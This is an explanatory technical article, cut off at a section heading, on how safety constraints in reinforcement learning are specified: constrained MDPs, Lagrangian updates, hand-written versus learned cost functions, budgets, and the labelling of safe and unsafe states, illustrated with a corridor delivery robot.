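# Safety constraints in reinforcement learning: learning them from labelled states or writing the cost function by hand

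## What a safety constraint is, and two ways to supply one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in some environment, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A safety constraint limits what the agent may do while collecting it. For example, a delivery robot should not run into people to save a few seconds. Somebody has to supply that limit in a form that a training algorithm can use. An engineer can write a formula that picks out dangerous situations, or people or programs can label examples as safe or unsafe and a model can learn the boundary from the labels.

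Suppose the robot delivers parcels in a corridor. At each moment it is in a *state*, which includes its speed and its distance to the nearest person. It takes an *action*, such as braking or speeding up, and receives a *reward*, a number that is higher the sooner the parcel arrives. A *policy* is the rule that picks the action in each state, and the choice can be random. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, here one delivery.

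### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual mathematical form of a safety constraint is the constrained Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, and not on anything earlier. The designer adds two things to the ordinary problem. One is a cost function, which gives each state, or each state and action, a number for how unsafe it is. The other is a budget d, the most total cost a policy may incur, on average, in an episode. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem in this form:

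> maximise E(r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T)
>
> subject to E(c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T) ≤ d

Here r and c are the reward and cost at each step, T is the last step, and E is the average over the episodes that a policy produces. The best policy is the one with the highest reward among those that keep to the budget. Many authors give later steps less weight, and a problem can have several cost functions, each with its own budget, as *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) sets out.

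The cost is often 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for any other, which makes the budget easy to interpret. If the corridor robot makes 500 decisions per delivery, a budget of 0.5 allows one unsafe step in every two deliveries, or 0.1% of all steps. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, recommend such costs because the designer can set a tolerable rate directly, without first training an unconstrained agent to see how large the costs tend to be.

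The budget limits only the average cost, so it can still allow a delivery with many unsafe steps. Ninety-nine deliveries with no unsafe steps and one with 50 also average 0.5 per delivery. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) therefore distinguishes among a limit on expected cost, a limit on the probability of any violation, and a requirement that the state never leave a safe set. If no cost is negative, a budget of zero avoids the problem with averages, because the average can be zero only if the policy has zero probability of incurring any cost.

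### Why the cost stays out of the reward

Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the agent does something dangerous may not make it safe, even if this seems simpler than a constraint. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of simulated robot tasks, gives the example of a car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and trips pay well enough, the car may do best by driving recklessly and paying the fines. Under a constraint, the designer instead chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

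Ray and colleagues point out that nobody can compute before training which penalty will produce a given level of safety. A small penalty leaves the agent unsafe, and a severe one may stop it from learning anything.

Roy and colleagues tested how well guessing penalty weights works as requirements are added. Their simulated agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping its energy from running out 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. With only the marker requirement, every weight satisfied it and many gave good performance. With the marker and the lava, 2 of the 49 combinations produced a policy that both met the requirements and did the task well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 did. A finer grid might have found one, so the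 experiment doesn't rule out good weights, but it shows how quickly the search grows, since each added requirement multiplies the number of combinations by seven.

Ray and colleagues add that a system is usually safe enough at some level of cost, and lowering the cost further makes it no safer in any useful sense. The budget sets that level, and a plain penalty has no equivalent. They also conjecture that separate costs will transfer between tasks better than rewards do, because a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building.

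### The Lagrangian method

Most of the training algorithms discussed here still use a penalty, but they adjust it during training. A Lagrangian method puts a weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier, on the cost and trains the policy on r − λc in place of r. It then measures the average total cost per episode, C, and updates the weight:

> λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

Here η is a step size. The penalty rises when cost is above the budget and falls when it is below. The maximum keeps λ from turning negative, which would reward the agent for danger. Bista describes λ as a learned price of violation. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) includes a simple working version that raises the penalty weight after an episode that breaks the constraint and lowers it otherwise.

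To illustrate the mechanism with invented numbers, suppose the corridor robot has only two policies. Driving fast earns a reward of 10 per delivery and involves 2 unsafe steps, while driving slowly earns 6 and involves none. The budget is 0.5, η is 0.5, and λ starts at 0.

- The fast policy scores 10 − 2λ, so at first it wins. It overspends by 1.5, and λ rises by 0.75 a round, to 0.75, then 1.5, then 2.25.
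- At 2.25 the fast policy scores only 5.5 and the slow one wins with 6. It underspends by 0.5, so λ falls by 0.25 a round.
- At exactly 2 the policies tie. Let the slow one win ties. At 1.75 driving fast pays again, λ jumps to 2.5, and the cycle repeats.

In each cycle of four rounds, the robot drives fast once and slowly three times. Its average cost is exactly 0.5, but its cost in each fast round is four times the budget.

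The best policy within the budget is to drive fast on a randomly chosen quarter of deliveries, which gives an average reward of 7. No fixed λ makes this mixture the only best policy. Below 2 the robot always drives fast, above 2 it always drives slowly, and at 2 every mixture scores the same. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a technical blog post, gives the general result that the best policy under a constraint may have to randomise, so even the ideal multiplier cannot turn the problem into an ordinary one with a single reward. In the post's simulation, which has one state and two actions, the same swinging appears when the multiplier changes slowly relative to the policy, and the policy settles when the multiplier changes faster than the policy.

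Real training runs also oscillate. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) calls the Lagrangian method easy to implement but notes that it often violates the constraint during training, which rules it out where early mistakes are unacceptable. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) adapted a method from control engineering so that the update also reacts to the current size of the violation and how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a controller that includes both the plain update and the 2020 version as special cases. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes instability as a broadly recognised difficulty, even with a single multiplier.

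Even so, the method does reduce costs. Ray and colleagues trained agents on 18 simulated tasks, with three random seeds each, and scaled the results so that PPO, a standard algorithm without constraints, scored 1 on each measure. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier scored 0.026 for cost above the limit and 0.24 for reward. Evidently, much of an unconstrained agent's reward in these tasks comes from driving through the hazards.

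### Three meanings of "unsafe"

Someone still has to decide which states should carry a cost. A person who calls a state unsafe may mean that harm has already happened, that nothing can now prevent it, or that it is likely.

The *failure set* contains the states in which the harm has already happened. For the corridor robot, these are the states in which it touches a person while moving.

The *inevitable-failure set* contains the states from which no available action can still prevent the harm. Control theorists call it the backward reachable tube. *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes* (2024) refers to its members as "doomed to fail" and gives a definition that comes to this:

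> { s : whatever the robot does from s onward, it enters the failure set at some point }

The inevitable-failure set contains the whole failure set and is usually larger, by an amount that depends on the machine. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) computed it for two simulated cars driving near the same round obstacle. Both cars had the same failure set, but the car with weaker steering and speed control had the larger inevitable-failure set. For a vehicle that could stop instantly, the two sets would be the same.

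Likely harm is a looser notion because it depends on how the robot will behave. A robot two metres from a person may have ample room to stop and still be at risk of hitting them if its policy tends to brake late. Someone also has to set a threshold by deciding, for example, whether a 5% chance of a collision counts.

Qadri and colleagues prove that with a budget of zero, the best policies are the same whether the cost is placed on failures themselves or on the inevitable-failure set, because a policy that never fails never enters a state from which failure is certain. The choice still matters for training, which has to find those policies. If only the collision has a cost, the agent must work out which earlier decision caused it. A cost on the inevitable-failure set arrives much closer to the mistake, which *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) describes in reinforcement-learning terms as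 an action that leads from a state with a way out to a state with none. With a budget above zero, the two choices are no longer equivalent, because the robot may pass through several states of inevitable failure before each collision and incur a cost in every one.

### The corridor robot

For the corridor robot the inevitable-failure set has a simple formula. Assume that the person stands still, that the robot cannot swerve, and that it brakes at once with all the grip its wheels have. Friction then slows it at a rate of friction × 9.81 metres per second squared, and its stopping distance is

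> v² / (2 × friction × 9.81)

with v the speed in metres per second. The robot's weight cancels out. Failure is inevitable when this distance is greater than the gap to the person. With a friction of 0.6 for a dry floor and 0.2 for a wet one, the distances are as follows.

| Speed | Stopping distance, dry floor | Stopping distance, wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 0.08 m | 0.25 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.19 m | 0.57 m |
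| 2.0 m/s | 0.34 m | 1.02 m |
| 2.5 m/s | 0.53 m | 1.59 m |

The robot observes its speed and the gap. It has no sensor for water on the floor.

At 2 m/s and 0.7 m from a person, the robot can stop with 0.36 m to spare on a dry floor. On a wet floor it hits the person at about 1.1 m/s, however hard it brakes. The robot's observations are the same in both cases, so any cost function that uses only speed and gap must give both the same value.

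*Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which failure is inevitable from a state if the system would fail under the worst disturbance that could occur. Qadri and colleagues name friction as one such disturbance. If every floor might be wet, a gap of 0.7 m at 2 m/s is always too small. This keeps the robot safe on wet floors but makes it slower than necessary on dry ones.

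### Writing the cost or learning it

Ray and colleagues consider the objection that a constraint only moves the problem, since a designer who can get the reward wrong can also get the cost wrong. They answer that people can teach a cost function by example, using existing techniques for learning rewards from human data. The objection still has force because the Lagrangian update enforces a bad cost function just as it does a good one, so it matters a lot where the cost function comes from.

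A *hand-written cost* is a cost that a designer states explicitly, as a formula or a program. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), for instance, assigns a cost when simulated robots enter marked areas or touch fragile objects. For the corridor robot, the designer might set the cost to 1 whenever v² / (2 × 0.2 × 9.81) exceeds the gap, and to 0 otherwise.

A *learned cost* is a cost function that an algorithm fits to safety judgements. The operator records the robot at work, labellers mark moments or stretches of the recordings as safe or unsafe, and a classifier learns to predict these labels from speed and gap. The classifier's output replaces the hand-written formula, and the rest of the training can stay the same.

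Writing the formula takes someone who knows the physics and can measure friction, but it then covers every speed without further work. Labelling takes many hours of watching, although a labeller can recognise a near miss without knowing any mechanics. That matters most where nobody has a formula. Qadri and colleagues give the example of an off-road vehicle that must avoid ground that would flip it over, a condition that is easy to describe but hard to write as a function.

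The two methods also tend to go wrong in different ways. Either can produce a *false safe*, which is a dangerous state that the constraint permits, or a *false unsafe*, which is a harmless state that it forbids. If the designer writes 0.6 for the friction, every gap between 0.34 and 1.02 m at 2 m/s becomes a false safe on a wet floor. If the designer writes 0.2, the same gaps become false unsafes on a dry floor. A single wrong constant moves the whole boundary in one direction. Labelling mistakes tend to be more scattered, unless the labellers share a misconception, and they do the most damage where there are few examples.

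A reviewer can read the formula, find the 0.2 and argue about it, but a neural network has no equivalent number to point to, so the reviewer has to feed it test states and look for wrong answers.

The formula applies the same physics in new states. At 3 m/s it requires 2.29 m, even if nobody ever drove the robot that fast. But it also treats the person as standing still, which is wrong when someone is walking towards the robot. A classifier trained only on speeds up to 2 m/s also gives an answer at 3 m/s, but nothing in its training ensures that the distance it classifies as safe grows with the square of the speed.

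## Writing the cost function by hand

To write a cost function, a designer lists the harms to prevent and picks variables that a program can measure and that track each harm. The designer then chooses how the cost depends on those variables, sets a budget, and looks for dangerous behaviour that the function gives a low cost. The designer can make mistakes at every step, and some never show up in the training results.

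### Harms and variables

If the designer leaves a harm out of a hand-written cost function, training gives the agent no reason to avoid it. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of eight simulated robot tasks, each with a hand-written cost function. In the Push task, a robot pushes a block to a goal across a floor with hazards on it. The cost function counts only the robot's own contact with hazards, and the block passes through them freely. This simplification is reasonable in a benchmark, but if the block were a trolley of parcels and the hazards were people, the robot could run the trolley into people without incurring any cost.

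The cost curve from such a training run would look excellent. To find the omission, someone has to watch recordings or check a record that does not depend on the cost function, such as incident reports. Designers also leave out harms because they are hard to express. Ji and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in Safety-Gymnasium, which doesn't fully cover constraints for people who work alongside AI systems. For the corridor robot, it is easy to write a cost for touching someone and much harder to write one for startling them.

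Some variables used in a simulator's cost function are also easy to measure on a real machine. In one Safety-Gymnasium task, a robotic hand receives a cost of 1 whenever a certain forefinger joint leaves the range from −10° to 10°, although the joint can turn twice as far. Real robotic hands can measure their joint angles, so the same rule would work on them.

A simulator also provides quantities that a real robot may be unable to measure, such as the friction of the floor. A designer can use them in the cost during training, because the policy never needs to calculate the cost. But the policy has to act on the robot's own sensors. If the corridor robot cannot detect water, a cost that uses the true friction will penalise it in some states and not in others that look identical to it. The cost then typically stays above the budget however long training runs, unless the robot gives up a lot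 of speed. After deployment, nobody can calculate the cost from the robot's logs to check whether the robot keeps to the constraint.

Sensors can also have gaps that the designer doesn't know about. Ji and colleagues found that one of the simulated distance sensors in Safety Gym, the predecessor of their benchmark, missed low-lying objects. An agent that relied on that sensor could incur costs for hitting things it couldn't detect.

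### The form of the cost

Most hand-written costs take one of three forms:

- An *indicator* is 1 when a variable x passes its limit and 0 otherwise.
- A *hinge* is w × max(0, x − limit), with w a weight, so it grows in proportion to the excess.
- A *depth* cost is max(0, 1 − distance/radius). It is 0 at the edge of a hazard zone and 1 at its centre.

Tomilin and colleagues use all three forms across five types of constraint.

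| Constraint in CRAX | What has a cost | Usual form |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Hitting a solid obstacle or entering a marked zone | Indicator for collisions, depth for round zones |
| Velocity | Exceeding a speed limit | Indicator, with a hinge as an option |
| Height | Rising above a limit, as under a low ceiling | Hinge |
| Contact | Touching the ground with a restricted foot | Indicator |
| Boundary | Leaving the permitted area | Indicator |

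An indicator cost keeps the budget easy to interpret, but it assigns the same cost per step to crossing the edge of a zone as to driving through its centre. Ji and colleagues criticise Safety Gym for reducing every cost to 0 or 1 by default, so that a robot that nudges a vase incurs the same cost as one that hits it hard. A hinge or depth cost reflects the severity of a violation, so the agent can lower its cost by making violations milder before it has learned to avoid them.

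But the budget becomes harder to interpret. In the CRAX task Pathway, where a two-legged robot has to place its feet between hazard zones, the cost grows with the square of the depth inside the zone. Suppose the designer of the corridor robot did the same with a 1 m zone around each person. A step at 0.9 m from the person would add 0.01 to the cost, and a step in contact with them would add 1. A budget of 0.5 would then allow either 50 steps at 0.9 m per delivery or one step of contact every second delivery. Few people would consider these equally bad. Giving contact a separate cost with its own budget is safer.

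### Two rules for the corridor robot

The simplest rule for the corridor robot is a fixed limit, which assigns a cost of 1 whenever the robot is within 1 m of a person. The alternative is the stopping-distance rule from the previous section, with the friction set for a wet floor. The table compares the two rules in five situations. Unless otherwise noted, the person stands still and the brakes act immediately.

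| Situation | Dangerous? | Fixed limit of 1 m | Stopping-distance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s, gap 0.8 m, wet floor | No, it needs 0.02 m | Forbids (false unsafe) | Permits |
| 2.5 m/s, gap 1.2 m, wet floor | Yes, it needs 1.59 m | Permits (false safe) | Forbids |
| 2.5 m/s, gap 1.2 m, dry floor | No, it needs 0.53 m | Permits | Forbids (false unsafe) |
| 1 m/s, gap 0.5 m, wet floor, person approaching at 1.4 m/s | Yes | Forbids | Permits (false safe) |
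| 2 m/s, gap 1.2 m, wet floor, brakes act after 0.2 s | Yes, it needs 1.42 m | Permits (false safe) | Permits (false safe) |

The fixed limit ignores speed, so it forbids a robot from approaching someone slowly to hand over a parcel but allows it to drive quickly towards them from 1.2 m away. The stopping-distance rule corrects both mistakes but makes others. For example, it allows the fourth situation, which the cruder fixed limit happens to forbid. In that situation, the robot and the person meet after 0.23 seconds, while the robot is still moving at 0.55 m/s.

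The designer can repair the stopping-distance rule by adding the brake delay t and the person's approach speed u. With μ for friction and g for 9.81, the cost is 1 whenever

> v·t + v²/(2μg) + u·(t + v/(μg)) > gap

The first two terms give the distance the robot travels before it stops, and the last gives the distance the person walks in that time. With t = 0.2 s, u = 1.4 m/s and μ = 0.2, the new rule judges four of the five situations correctly but still forbids the harmless one on the dry floor. It also requires a large gap, 3.1 m at 2 m/s. It even penalises a parked robot when someone comes within 0.28 m, so it needs an exemption for stationary robots.

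The strongest argument for writing the cost function by hand is that it is easy to revise. The repair took one line and no new data. A colleague can ask why u is 1.4 and whether children run in this corridor, change the number to 3, and work out the new gaps before any training. Like the old rule, the new one applies at speeds nobody has tried, including those too dangerous to stage to collect examples.

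The policy needs retraining after each change, but this can be quick in simulation. Tomilin and colleagues report that 500 million steps of training on a simulated arm took 13 minutes on one graphics processor. They create difficulty levels by editing single numbers, such as the simulated humanoid's speed limit, which falls from 1.41 to 1.06 to 0.71 m/s. These limits are fractions of the speed that an unconstrained agent reaches, which is a sensible way to grade difficulty, but a real robot's limit should be based on the speed at which it would hurt someone.

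### Looking for loopholes

A rule can classify single states reasonably well and still encourage dangerous behaviour over a whole episode. If a person stands 0.6 m to the side of the robot's path, the robot is too close under the fixed limit for 1.6 m of its route. At ten decisions per second, that stretch takes 32 unsafe steps at 0.5 m/s but only 8 at 2 m/s. The rule therefore encourages the robot to speed up next to people.

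He, Zhao and Liu (2023), in *AutoCost*, tested a cost with a different loophole. At each step, the cost was the previous distance to the nearest hazard minus the current distance, so approaching a hazard had a positive cost and retreating had a negative one. Over an episode, all the intermediate distances cancel:

> (d₀ − d₁) + (d₁ − d₂) + … + (d_{T−1} − d_T) = d₀ − d_T

An agent that starts 2 m from a hazard, drives straight through it and stops 2 m beyond it has a total cost of zero. With this cost and a budget of zero, both algorithms that He and colleagues tried kept violating the original constraint. The researchers attribute this to the cost's negative values, which make a budget of zero meaningless.

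The designer also has to choose whether a cost applies to an event or to a condition. Ji and colleagues describe the cost in their Circle task both as a penalty for crossing a wall from the inside to the outside and as a formula that penalises every step spent outside. If a designer penalised only the crossing, an agent could leave once, incur a cost of 1, and stay outside for the rest of the episode without further cost.

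A designer can find many loopholes in a cost function before training by scripting a few deliberately dangerous policies and adding up their costs. Any dangerous policy with a low total points to a loophole. The designer can also test the cost budget by checking that a policy trained without constraints exceeds it and that a policy that meets it still does the task.

Some CRAX tasks fail these checks. The budget is 25 per episode, and Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its cost is lower. Agents trained with PPO on reward alone had an average cost of 15.0 on the easiest level of Pathway and 20.2 on the easiest level of Height. Both therefore count as safe, although nothing in their training discouraged them from stepping into hazards or standing too tall. Tomilin and colleagues note that the budget has no effect on these two tasks. At the hardest level, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier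 kept to the budget on every task, but its reward was 0.0 on the one that requires a six-legged robot to walk with four of its feet off the ground.

### Costs that give no warning

Indicator, hinge and depth costs are all zero until the agent crosses the limit. A robot one centimetre outside a hazard zone incurs the same zero cost as one on the far side of the room, so the agent gets little information about near misses during training.

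He and colleagues suspected that this was why agents in Safety Gym kept violating their constraints even with a budget of zero. They trained agents with PPO plus a Lagrange multiplier and with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which tries to keep every policy update within the constraint. The average cost fell to 0.5 when the budget was 0.5, but when the budget was zero, it came close to zero and never settled there, which is the usual symptom of this problem.

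The first attempt at a fix by hand was to set a cost budget of −1. No policy can meet that budget, since costs cannot be negative in the original tasks, but it made CPO reduce costs at every update. CPO then reached zero violations and lost much of its reward, while the Lagrangian method hardly changed. The second attempt used a cost function that added up only the steps that brought the agent closer to a hazard and ignored its retreats. CPO again reached zero violations at a heavy loss of reward, and the Lagrangian method came close to zero while still doing the task well. A 0/1 version of the same cost badly hurt the reward of both methods, perhaps partly because its formula also penalises an agent for keeping a constant distance from a hazard.

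He and colleagues then automated the search for an extra cost to add to the original one. Each candidate was a tiny neural network with 41 parameters, whose inputs were the sensor readings for hazards. The search worked as follows:

1. Generate 50 candidates at random.
2. Train one agent with CPO and one with the Lagrangian method on each candidate, which makes 100 training runs per round.
3. Rank the candidates by how often the trained agents violate the original constraint, and keep the best 10%. If more than 10% produce no violations, keep those with the highest reward.
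4. Create the next round by adding random noise to the surviving parameters or rescaling them, and repeat from step 2.

No candidate cost function in the first round eliminated violations, but a growing number did in later rounds. Tairan He and colleagues took the one with the highest reward and tested it, without further search, on other tasks, obstacles and robots. Both CPO and the Lagrangian method reached zero violations with a wheeled robot, but only the Lagrangian method did with a four-legged robot, because CPO never learned the task. The extra cost generally lowered the reward.

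A map of the chosen cost function shows positive values in a band around each hazard, so the search had essentially found a safety margin. An engineer could have thought of that, so He and colleagues also tested margins set by hand. Their "3x" margin also eliminated violations, but with much less reward, and it required the exact distance to each hazard, whereas the searched cost used only sensor readings. The experiment therefore supports writing a margin into the cost more clearly than it supports abandoning hand-written costs. The stopping-distance rule already includes such a margin, since it penalises the robot well before a collision.

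More recent work puts part of the blame on the training algorithm. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, point out that these algorithms learn to predict the future cost of each action and then favour actions with low predictions. Every prediction has some error, and the lowest ones tend to be those whose error is downward. If Q is the true future cost and ε is an error that averages zero, then

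> E[min(Q + ε)] ≤ min Q

where the minimum is over the available actions. To test this, Gao and colleagues compared the predictions with the average cost of 1,000 episodes. The predictions were consistently too low, both for CPO and for the 2020 Lagrangian method that reacts to the size and trend of violations. Their remedy stores unsafe states that the agent has visited and adds a cost to states that resemble them. If this explanation is right, even a well-written cost can leave some violations, and a margin partly makes up for predictions that are too low.

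### Choosing the budget

Ji and colleagues use a budget of 25 for all the algorithms they compare, and Tomilin and colleagues use 25 as their default. An episode in CRAX lasts between 200 and 2,000 steps. If each violation adds 1 to the cost, a budget of 25 allows violations in 12.5% of the steps of the shortest episodes and 1.25% of the steps of the longest. A common budget makes algorithms easier to compare, but it isn't based on how much harm is acceptable in each task.

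Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, accept positive budgets for costs such as wear or battery use, where the average is what matters, but object to them for any serious harm. No number of catastrophes is acceptable, so a positive budget for them cannot come from the safety requirement. In practice, people adjust the budget until training produces a useful policy, so tuning it also changes what counts as safe.

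To show the effect, Wagner and colleagues trained four existing algorithms with budgets of 0 and 15 and measured the share of episodes without violations. The results for CPO are below, where "safe reward" is the average reward when every episode with a violation counts as zero.

| Task | Violation-free episodes, budget 0 → 15 | Safe reward, budget 0 → 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Car Circle: drive in a circle without leaving a marked area | 99% → 54% | 0.96 → 8.3 |
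| Point Goal: reach goals among hazards | 86% → 69% | −1.3 → 0.29 |
| Swimmer Velocity: swim forward below a speed limit | 99% → 0.1% | −3.8 → 0.001 |

Wagner and colleagues conclude that on the easier tasks, including Car Circle, the larger budget made agents less safe without substantially improving their reward. This holds for one of the Lagrangian algorithms, whose safe reward on Car Circle fell from 11 to 6.8, but not for CPO, which barely did the task with a budget of zero and did it much better with 15. A designer whose robot won't move may therefore be tempted to raise the budget, since that can get it moving and the only trace may be a changed number in a settings file. If nobody can say how much harm that number represents, the budget was probably tuned.

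The agent is also likely to use up whatever cost budget it is given. On the easiest level of the CRAX task Goal, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier ended with an average cost of 24.9 against a budget of 25. When Tomilin and colleagues tried budgets of 15, 25 and 35, this algorithm adapted to each. Tightening the budget from 25 to 15 lowered its reward more than loosening it from 25 to 35 raised it.

A budget of zero creates a separate problem for Lagrangian methods because the average cost can never be below zero, so the penalty weight can rise but never fall. Wagner and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm without a budget. At every update, it looks for the largest cost reduction that a small change to the policy could achieve, and requires the update to achieve a fixed share of that reduction, normally 75%. The rest of the change can be used to increase reward.

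On Car Circle, 99% of this algorithm's episodes had no violation. On Point Goal, the figure was 68%, with an average cost of 18. That agent would meet the usual budget of 25, even though about one episode in three contained a violation and those episodes had an average cost of about 56. This simulated case shows how an agent can satisfy a standard written constraint and still be unsafe. The 75% is also a tuning parameter, and raising it gives more safe episodes but less reward. Changing it doesn't alter the definition of safety, so Wagner and colleagues do achieve the separation they argue for, but the resulting agent's safety still depends on how this parameter is tuned.

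The main reply is that some risks can be limited but not eliminated. Tomilin and colleagues contrast control of a nuclear reactor, which tolerates no error, with a self-driving car, which has imperfect sensors and shares the road with unpredictable pedestrians. No driving policy can rule out every collision, so with a budget of zero the car may have to stay parked. This answers the claim that a positive budget is always a mistake, but it doesn't justify any particular number or adjusting the number to make training easier.

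For the corridor robot, the two positions are easier to reconcile if the designer separates what the robot does from what happens to it. Suppose someone steps out of a doorway 0.3 m ahead on a wet floor. The robot can stop in time only if it is moving at less than about 1.1 m/s. If the gap is 5 cm, the limit is about 0.4 m/s. A budget of zero for all collisions would bring the robot almost to a halt at every door. The designer could instead set a budget of zero for exceeding 1 m/s near a doorway, which the robot can always obey, and a separate small budget for the collisions that still happen. Whoever runs the building would have to agree to the collision budget before training starts.

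## Collecting safety labels

The main argument for labels is that people can often recognise danger that they cannot put into a formula. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, cite a surgical robot that must handle soft tissue gently, a requirement that is hard to express in equations. They add that some safety standards are subjective, such as how fast a drone may fly near someone. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, make a similar case for self-driving cars, where a hand-written cost function would have to cover aggressive lane changes and risky overtaking, and account for every vehicle and pedestrian nearby.

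Using labels still requires someone to decide what labellers look at, which question they answer, and how to show them dangerous situations without causing any.

### What the labeller judges

If the corridor robot makes ten decisions per second, a delivery of 500 decisions lasts 50 seconds. The table shows what it takes to label one such delivery.

| What the labeller judges | Work | Information in the answer | Typical error |
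|---|---|---|---|
| A state | 500 answers | Whether that moment is safe | Misjudging speed from a still image |
| A state with an action | 500 answers, or more to cover actions the robot didn't take | Whether that action is safe in that state | Mispredicting what the action leads to |
| A segment of 20 states | 25 answers | "Safe" clears all 20 states, while "unsafe" means that at least one is dangerous | Harmless states share the label of a dangerous neighbour |
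| The whole delivery | 1 answer | The same, for all 500 states | Overlooking a brief danger |
| The moment to stop the robot | 50 seconds of watching and at most one stop | The state at which the run became unsafe | Stopping too early or too late |
| Which of two clips is safer | 1 answer per pair | A ranking, which leaves open whether either clip is safe | Choosing the clip with the better driving |

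Labels for single states are the most precise, but labelling many states takes time. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) reports an average labelling time of 1.66 seconds per state in a simulated car-racing task. At that rate, one delivery takes about 14 minutes.

The action matters most when a state is only just safe. At 2 m/s on a wet floor and 1.1 m from a person, the robot can avoid a collision if it brakes now, because it needs 1.02 m to stop. If it drives on for one more decision, the gap shrinks to 0.9 m, which is too short to stop in. A label for the state alone would be the same for both actions.

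To reduce labelling work, Chirra and colleagues have the labeller watch a whole episode and then judge it segment by segment. Longer segments require fewer labels, but each "unsafe" label then covers more harmless states, and the training algorithm has to infer which states were unsafe. They therefore suggest labelling whole episodes in simple environments and using shorter segments where episodes are long and violations rare.

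Stopping a run takes even less effort. A researcher in Feldman's group watched 200 simulated drone flights and stopped the 45 that seemed unlikely to pass through a gate. But an observer may react too late. At 2 m/s, the corridor robot gets 1 m closer to the person during a half-second delay. Feldman and colleagues suggest marking a state several steps before the failure instead, which is easy to do in a recording.

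Comparisons suit people who can rank two clips but would struggle to score either. In the car-racing task, each comparison took 7.09 seconds on average. For the same human time, comparisons produced better driving than labels for single states, but they did not clearly make the car safer. Kazantzidis and colleagues then had the labeller first judge whether each clip was safe, and compare the two only if both were. This raised the average to 7.88 seconds, and the resulting car left the road significantly less often, though it also drove more slowly through turns. Someone who prefers one clip may be judging either safety or task performance. According to *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026), established methods for learning constraints from human feedback also need the two kept separate.

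Chirra and colleagues prefer yes-or-no answers to numeric scores because people are less consistent with numbers. Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022), in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, agree that such answers are more natural for people but show how little they reveal about where the boundary between safe and unsafe lies. Suppose a labeller marks the robot at 2 m/s on a wet floor as safe at 1.5 m and unsafe at 0.5 m. The boundary could be anywhere between those distances, whereas a reliable estimate that the robot had 0.48 m to spare at 1.5 m would place it at 1.02 m. Their algorithm therefore asks for a label only where the boundaries that fit all earlier answers would give different labels.

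### The question the labeller answers

Suppose a recording shows the corridor robot driving at a steady 2 m/s into a padded dummy on a wet floor. The camera takes ten frames per second, and the last frame shows the contact. The labels for this recording depend on the question asked about it.

| Question | Frames judged unsafe | Where the boundary lies |
|---|---|---|
| Has it hit someone? | The last 1 | At contact |
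| Can it still stop? | The last 6 | At 1.02 m |
| Would you be uneasy? | The last 11, if the labeller wants 2 m of space | Wherever that labeller's unease begins |

All of these labels correctly answer the question asked. Labels from the first question mark the failure set, those from the second mark the inevitable-failure set, and those from the third come closer to marking states where harm is likely.

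"Has it hit someone?" is the easiest question to answer consistently. "Can it still stop?" gives the agent an earlier warning, but the labeller must estimate a stopping distance. A labeller who doesn't notice that the floor is wet will put the boundary at 0.34 m and mark only the last two frames. Asking about unease can catch harms such as startling someone, but answers vary from person to person. If the instruction is just "mark what is unsafe", each labeller has to choose one of these meanings, and the pooled labels may describe a boundary that none of them had in mind.

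The instructions in published studies leave some decisions to the labellers. Chirra and colleagues tell labellers to call a segment unsafe if any state in it is unsafe. They expect less consistent answers if labellers count the unsafe states or use their own judgement. The rule doesn't specify which states are unsafe. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022), contractors scored videos of a simulated agent near a cliff edge. They had to treat the edge as "all or nothing", giving the lowest score as soon as the agent came too close and no mildly negative scores before that. The contractors judged how close was too close, using example pictures as a guide.

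Careful labellers given the same instruction can still disagree near the boundary between safe and unsafe. Kazantzidis and colleagues had a second person answer all 600 of their car-racing comparisons. When at least one clip was unsafe and both people gave an answer, they disagreed in about 2% of cases, compared with 23% when both clips were safe. The second labeller tended to accept driving at the very edge of the road, which the first had marked unsafe or skipped. The car trained on the second labeller's answers also stayed on the road, but it approached the edge slightly more often.

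Feldman and colleagues propose checking for such differences before pooling the labels. The designer fits a separate unsafe region to each labeller's stops and counts how many of the other labeller's stops fall inside it. If the regions don't match, the designer can keep both and treat a state as unsafe when it lies in either.

### Blocking dangerous actions

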